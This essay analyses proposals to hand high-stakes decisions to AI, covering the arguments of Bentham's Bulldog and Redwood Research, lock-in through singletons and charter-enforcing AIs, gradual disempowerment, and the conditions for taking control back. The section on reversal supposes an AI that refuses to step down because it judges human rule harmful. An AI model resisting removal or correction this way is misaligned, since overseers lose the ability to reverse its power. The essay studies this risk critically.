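An expiry date forces the board to decide again whether it wants the system. The mandate might end after two rounds, or sooner if the developer replaces the model, since tests of the old version may not apply to the new one. If renewal needed everyone's consent, one state could block it, as the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body. Renewal by a two-thirds vote would prevent this. Ending a mandate can't undo harm from grants already paid, however. The board also needs a workable alternative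 when it votes, so its staff should stay in practice by running an occasional round without the system. This would take time and perhaps reduce accuracy somewhat.

The combined cost of these safeguards hardly depends on the size of the mandate. If the models, audits and appeals cost USD 2 million a round, they take 5 percent of a 40 million pool but only 0.6 percent of the 342 million in the fund's first round. A board that wants to reduce overheads as a share of funding therefore has a reason to give the system a larger mandate, whether or not the system's record justifies it.

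## Handing the largest decisions to AI, and whether that could be reversed

A climate fund's board can end an AI system's mandate because it still controls the money and can do the work itself. Some people have predicted or proposed a much larger transfer, usually called a handoff, in which AI systems would decide whether countries go to war, what rights new kinds of minds should have, or who gets the resources of other planets. After a large enough handoff, there might be no institution that could end it.

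### Trust and decisions

People hand over trust when they put an AI system in a position to do them great harm and rely on it not to. They hand over decisions when they go along with what the system chooses, even if a human still formally approves it. A system that runs a country's missile-warning radar requires a great deal of trust even if it never recommends anything, because it could report an attack that isn't happening. A system that chooses which bridges to repair makes decisions but needs little trust if engineers can inspect the bridges and change the list.

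An AI system can be trustworthy and still be unfit to decide. An AI negotiator might never lie to its government or disobey it, yet accept a higher risk of war than the government would.

A leader can hand over both without any change in the law. Suppose only the president may mobilise the army, and she does so whenever she thinks the chance of an attack is above 30 percent. An AI system reads the satellite images and intercepted messages and writes her briefing. She keeps the army in its barracks if the system's estimate is 25 percent and sends it to the border if the estimate is 35 percent. She signs every order and follows her own rule, but the estimate determines what she does. She has also handed over trust if she has no other way to tell when an estimate is false. Human analysts could give her another way by making their own estimates from the same raw material, and she could see how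 often theirs and the system's fall on different sides of 30 percent.

Both kinds of handoff come in degrees, so people may disagree about whether one has happened. Every government trusts its army not to seize power, and few people would call that handing over the country. Soldiers have families, rival commanders and different political views, which make it hard for them to betray the government together. Thousands of copies of one AI model might have fewer such divisions.

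### An argument for handing over

Most people who write about a full handoff treat it as a danger. The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein thinks people should aim for one, if they can meet certain conditions first. Under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, he argues roughly as follows:

1. Present human values probably contain serious mistakes. Nearly every past society oppressed people for irrelevant reasons, fought needless wars or tortured prisoners, and it would be suspicious if the present one were the first exception.
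2. Such mistakes will cost far more in the future, because advanced technology will let people affect many more beings.
3. Good advice won't be enough to correct them. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop, and they would probably also ignore an AI that told them to care about wild animals.
4. AI systems could become more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than human leaders, and could go on revising their values in response to good arguments.
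5. Values will change anyway unless somebody fixes them in place. Fixing them would preserve today's mistakes, and leaving them to drift would favour whichever values spread best.

He concludes that AIs that reflect on ethics should eventually make most high-stakes decisions.

He guesses that a future based on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future, and that a future nobody steers would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. If he is right, carrying on as now would lose more than 99 percent of the possible value.

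An example shows why he thinks the losses could be so large. Suppose one future has 1,000 billion people with a welfare of 1 each, and another has 10 billion with 50 each. The first is better under a theory that ranks futures by total welfare, because its total is twice as large. A critical-level theory instead adds up how far each person's welfare is above or below a threshold. With a threshold of 5, the first future is worth −4,000 billion and the second 450 billion. The better future under one theory is a disaster under the other, so an AI that settled on the wrong theory could do enormous damage.

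The first premise is hard to deny, though people know about many past mistakes because later generations recognised and corrected them. The third premise seems too pessimistic about governments. Laws can achieve what individuals lack the will to do alone, as when the British parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that human decisions have improved but doubts they will improve fast enough.

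He would not hand the largest decisions to today's models. He wants strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, are good at philosophy, have stable preferences and won't lock in their values too early. He also wants them to be far more intelligent than people before they make most decisions, and to do well first in lower-stakes roles, such as running a company. He considers current AIs nicer and more reflective than people, but Payne's simulated nuclear crises suggest that this may be truer of their conversation than of their actions.

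### Checking a machine's ethics

People can test a chess program by seeing whether it wins, but nobody has a list of correct answers for testing an AI's ethical judgment. If human graders reward conclusions they already share, the AI will learn to agree with them, while rewarding surprising conclusions may teach it to give strange ones.

Forethought, a research organisation where Adelstein was a visiting scholar, interviewed him about such tests. He and Fin Moorhouse discussed having AIs design tests of philosophical skill, and training several AIs with different standards of reasoning to see whether they reach the same conclusions. Moorhouse doubted that AIs could evaluate themselves as well as the plan requires. Agreement between models would also be weak evidence that their conclusions are correct, because they share many errors.

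If nobody can be sure that the AIs are better, people might want to keep a veto. Bentham's Bulldog replies that a beginner with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would only make him play worse. But a bad chess move loses at most one game. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions, of which 999 gain 1 unit each and one is a disaster. Human reviewers block a tenth of the good decisions and have an even chance of stopping the disaster. Their veto loses about 100 units of gains, so it is worth having if the disaster would lose more than 200. Even poor judges can therefore be useful if mistakes are rare but very large, and his second premise is that future mistakes will be very large. The veto would do more harm in an emergency, when a delay could cause the disaster.

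A reader who replied to him on Forethought's website raised a different problem. Companies and states can rewrite an AI in a way that nobody can rewrite a person, so they could build virtuous AIs to encourage a handoff and then change them. He answered that AIs under such control presumably wouldn't be virtuous. That doesn't answer the objection, because the AIs might be virtuous until somebody changed them. His post has better suggestions, including an international project to build the AIs and a rule that leading companies' models must all agree on a plan. That rule would stop one company from acting alone, but it wouldn't stop a few companies that colluded.

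### Where moral reflection could lead

An AI could reason carefully and reach conclusions that almost no human would accept. Bentham's Bulldog would tell it to pursue what is objectively best, if anything is, and otherwise to pursue a compromise between the views people would hold after reflection. This goes further than Yudkowsky's proposal, which starts from what humanity would want.

He defends following such conclusions with the example of someone about to drink from a glass. If they would refuse the drink on learning that it was poisoned, they have a reason to refuse it now. He thinks people likewise have a reason to follow the values they would hold if they reflected better. In one of the replies on Forethought's website, written at a reader's request, an AI points out that learning about the poison changes a belief but not the wish to stay alive, whereas moral reflection might change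 what a person wants. This is a good objection, at least for anyone who doubts that there are moral truths to discover.

Another reader asked how an AI could be aligned with human values and also willing to overturn them. This is a practical problem, because developers check alignment largely by seeing whether a model does what people want. That test could reject the kind of AI that Bentham's Bulldog hopes for. If developers relaxed it, they would find it harder to tell a moral discovery from a fault in the model.

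He replies that values will become unfamiliar whatever people do, and that parents already leave the future to children who will disagree with them. But children grow up among the people they replace, and usually share enough of their feelings to understand what they are giving up. An AI's values could change much faster, and for reasons no person could understand.

If there are no moral truths, the AI would have to find a compromise, which would require knowing what people value. A reader who voted for Brexit complained on the same website that people keep explaining that vote and always get the reasons wrong. An AI could ask people directly, but collecting billions of honest and well-considered answers would take time, and speed is one reason for a handoff.

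### What people would lose

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of loss. In domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build good lives. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. Bales finds that the most radical losses would require extremely powerful AI. The paper discusses AIs that seize power, but its terms also help to describe a voluntary handoff.

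Handing the largest decisions entirely to AI would disenfranchise humanity almost by definition, though most people already have next to no influence over wars or trade rules. It would not necessarily incapacitate anyone, and people might have more freedom in their daily lives than they do now. Whether the AIs would dominate people, in the sense used in republican political theory, depends mainly on whether people could still contest and remove the AIs.

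Bentham's Bulldog suspects that having a say matters mainly because it leads to better decisions. He notes that citizens let representatives decide for them, bar children from voting and don't hold elections on cancer research. These comparisons are limited, because voters can dismiss their representatives, children grow up, and patients can refuse treatment.

He also cites an estimate by Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, and concludes that a handoff would probably benefit billions of beings for each person who lost a say. Even if there were only one chance in a million that such minds would exist and matter, the expected number would still be a billion for each human. Because the conclusion holds at such low odds, almost no evidence could overturn it, which is a reason to be wary of the argument. He also suggests giving digital minds the vote, but in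 a country of 50 million voters, a company could then win every election by running 51 million copies of a model.

He offers a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Humans could then keep control of nearly everything that states now bargain over, from fisheries to borders. This makes the proposal easier to accept but removes most of its consequences for global governance.

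### Deferring on risk but not on values

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* proposes a narrower handoff. AIs would do nearly all the work of managing the dangers of powerful AI and any other serious concurrent risks. Humans would keep control of long-run questions of value, such as how to govern Earth. The AIs should leave people's options open and accept correction from a group of humans or a human-run institution.

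This proposal still requires a great deal of trust in AI. Redwood Research accepts that humans would be in trouble if they fully deferred to AIs with seriously wrong goals. It considers deferring in a hurry hugely risky and would much rather have more time, but thinks deferring may be the best option if there is no more time. Its AIs would deal with the emergency and leave people to choose what came next, whereas Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to make that choice too.

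Risk is hard to separate from values, however. Suppose the president's country and a rival both claim a province, and the chance of war between them is 1 percent a year. An AI finds that giving up the province would halve that chance. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one war would fall from about 39 percent to 22 percent. Whether this justifies abandoning the people who live in the province is also a question about values. If the AI could give up the province on its own authority, it could use the same reasoning to take over most of foreign policy.

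Redwood Research mentions part of the United States government as an example of an institution that might correct the AIs. That would keep humans in control, but the UN's other 192 members might have little more say in governing Earth than they would under an AI.

Bentham's Bulldog would object that humans in charge of questions of value would ignore the AIs' best moral advice. Humans might do so, but they could still hand over more control later, once they had better evidence. The case for waiting is stronger if handing over control would be hard to undo.

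### Three routes to lock-in

Lock-in occurs when values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. The Security Council's permanent seats are a mild example, since the states that hold them must agree to any amendment. An AI could make an arrangement last much longer.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes one way that handing decisions to AI could become very hard to reverse. Regimes often change because rulers die, their successors want something else or officials disobey. An AI system that enforces a charter does not age, and it can keep exact copies of the charter and of itself in many places. If each copy has a 1 percent chance a year of corruption, errors are independent and the majority repairs any copy that differs, corruption reaches a majority of five copies about once in 100,000 years, and a majority of eleven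 about once in two billion. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions of years.

An exact copy of a charter keeps any flaws and ambiguities in the original. If the charter gives a seat to every state with a territory, for example, the system has to decide whether an island state keeps its seat after the sea covers its land. The institution could also store AI systems that know what the charter's drafters meant, but the drafters may never have considered the question. The blogger Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he lists this claim among his weakest points and calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy."

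Another route is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxes and territory. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could all be singletons. A singleton could end arms races because it would have no rivals. But if it went bad, so would the whole civilisation. Today a badly governed country can lose people to its neighbours or copy what works elsewhere, but a singleton would have no other countries to lose people to or learn from. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be able to suppress every internal challenge and last forever.

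A singleton's values aren't necessarily permanent, since a singleton could be a world democracy that later changes its mind. *What is lock-in?* gives Riedel's definition, under which values are locked in if an AI singleton holds them and they don't change over time. Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, partly because human societies have grown from small bands into states and international bodies. But the trend is less clear than this suggests, because empires also break up, and the UN has grown from 51 members to 193 largely because they did. Bostrom adds that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies, which would restore some of the lost protection.

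A third route requires no founding decision. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and economies serve people partly because states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on people's work, and AI reduces this to 10 percent. The government would then lose much less revenue by neglecting those people's health or schooling. If AI also replaced soldiers and police, those who might have refused an unjust order would no longer be there to do so.

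Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. People could lose their influence even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked. A country that refused to rely on AI in this way might fall behind its rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that one part of society can't be relied on to correct another. For example, they say that if governments shared out the wealth that AI produced, citizens who lived on the payments would depend even more on the state just as it came to need them less. They suggest measuring human influence, taxing income from AI and building AI delegates to represent people's interests. But they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process.

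Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account describes the forces that would push people aside but leaves out those that would resist. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over new technology, so the process could stop, reverse or end in open conflict. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that surveillance could defeat it and that countries that held back would lose out to competitors. Jedlička is still right that they give no strong reason to expect resistance to fail everywhere. Norway, which became rich from oil and remained a democracy, is also a partial counterexample to the claim about taxes, though it was already a democracy when it found the oil.

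### What taking back control would need

To take back decisions handed to AI, people would need the skill to do the work themselves, institutions that could act, a lawful way to start the process, and an AI system that complied. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of being available when needed, the chance of having all four would be about 41 percent. A government could improve those odds by maintaining all four, but it might let them decay if it was happy with its AI.

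Skill can disappear without anyone noticing. Suppose the president's intelligence service has 200 analysts, loses 8 percent of them each year and stops training replacements because the AI does better work. After 20 years, about 38 will remain. If they have only reviewed the AI's reports, they may sound competent but be unable to produce an assessment themselves. Some people therefore need to keep producing complete assessments, even if that looks wasteful as the AI improves.

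To reverse the handoff, institutions also need control of the infrastructure the AI depends on. A parliament might vote to end the handoff, but if AI systems ran the police, the payments network and the data centres, those same systems would have to carry out the order. Separate communications and human control of the electricity supply would help, though shutting down the AI systems could also disrupt any hospitals and water plants that depend on them.

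Bentham's Bulldog suggests a procedure like a constitutional convention as the lawful trigger. The outcome would depend heavily on the default. Suppose an assembly of 100 members needs 51 votes to pass any measure, and 45 want to keep the AI, 45 want to end its authority and 10 are undecided. If the authority continues until the assembly ends it, the AI stays, but if it expires unless the assembly renews it, control returns to humans. The members also need information from a source other than the AI, or they may never learn that they have a reason to vote.

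The last requirement is the hardest to guarantee. The Roman Republic gave dictators emergency powers for up to six months, and for centuries the dictators gave them up. In 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. His opponents could remove him only by killing him, and the republic did not recover. If an AI were much more capable than the people who dismissed it, their legal power to take back decisions would depend on its willingness to step down, and so on whether they had been right to trust it.

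An AI that acts on its own moral conclusions could be especially hard to remove from power. If it sincerely believed that human rule would cause terrible suffering, its virtue would give it a reason to refuse to step down. Bentham's Bulldog would train AIs to worry about lock-in, which should help, but he would also let them lock in values once they are sufficiently certain. Redwood Research's aim of keeping AIs open to human correction is much more compatible with reversal, but it would also let humans overrule an AI that is right.

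Bentham's Bulldog also denies that leaving power with humans is the safer starting point. Humans have locked in harmful institutions too, and power could in principle pass from humans to AI or back again. This is a fair warning against delay for its own sake. But human rulers age, quarrel and depend on other people, so others have usually managed to replace them eventually. Nobody has yet shown that people could also replace a highly capable AI.

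### Binding promises between rivals

Being able to reverse a handoff also has a drawback, because a promise is worth less to one side if the other can take it back. Suppose the president's country and its rival can each keep to a missile limit or break it. Each gets 3 units if both keep to it and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that state gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each state does better by breaking the limit whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. An AI enforcer that imposed a penalty of more than 1 unit would make keeping the limit the better choice for both. But the penalty would deter neither state if either could switch the enforcer off at will.

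The Forethought interview discussed both a reversible handoff and one in which we "tie ourselves to the mast." In the Greek story, Odysseus had his crew plug their ears and tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The crew, who could have released him, ignored his orders until the ship had passed, so his commitment was binding but temporary.

States could let an AI enforce a treaty between them and keep the right to withdraw after a notice period. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles allowed either side to leave after six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2019. An AI enforcer could keep inspecting both sides throughout a notice period of several years, so the state that wanted to leave would gain no head start. The two states could also end the arrangement sooner if both agreed. Each would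 still have to trust that the enforcer did not secretly favour the other, because inspecting a model's code can't yet show whether it does.

Whether a permanent treaty is better than one with an exit depends on how likely each is to go wrong and how much harm would follow. Suppose a treaty with an exit has a 20 percent chance of collapsing into a war that does 50 units of harm, for an expected harm of 10. A permanent treaty never collapses, but has a 5 percent chance of entrenching bad terms that do 300 units of harm over the following centuries, for an expected harm of 15. The treaty with an exit is better here, but the permanent one would be better if the chance of collapse were above 30 percent. Bad terms can do more harm the longer a treaty binds people, so permanent enforcement is easier to justify for a ban on one kind of weapon than for a charter that also fixes borders, voting rights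 or the distribution of wealth.

A system strong enough to hold two nuclear powers to their promises could probably impose the same terms on every other country. Smaller countries would therefore have good reason to demand, before the system was switched on, a vote on ending it.
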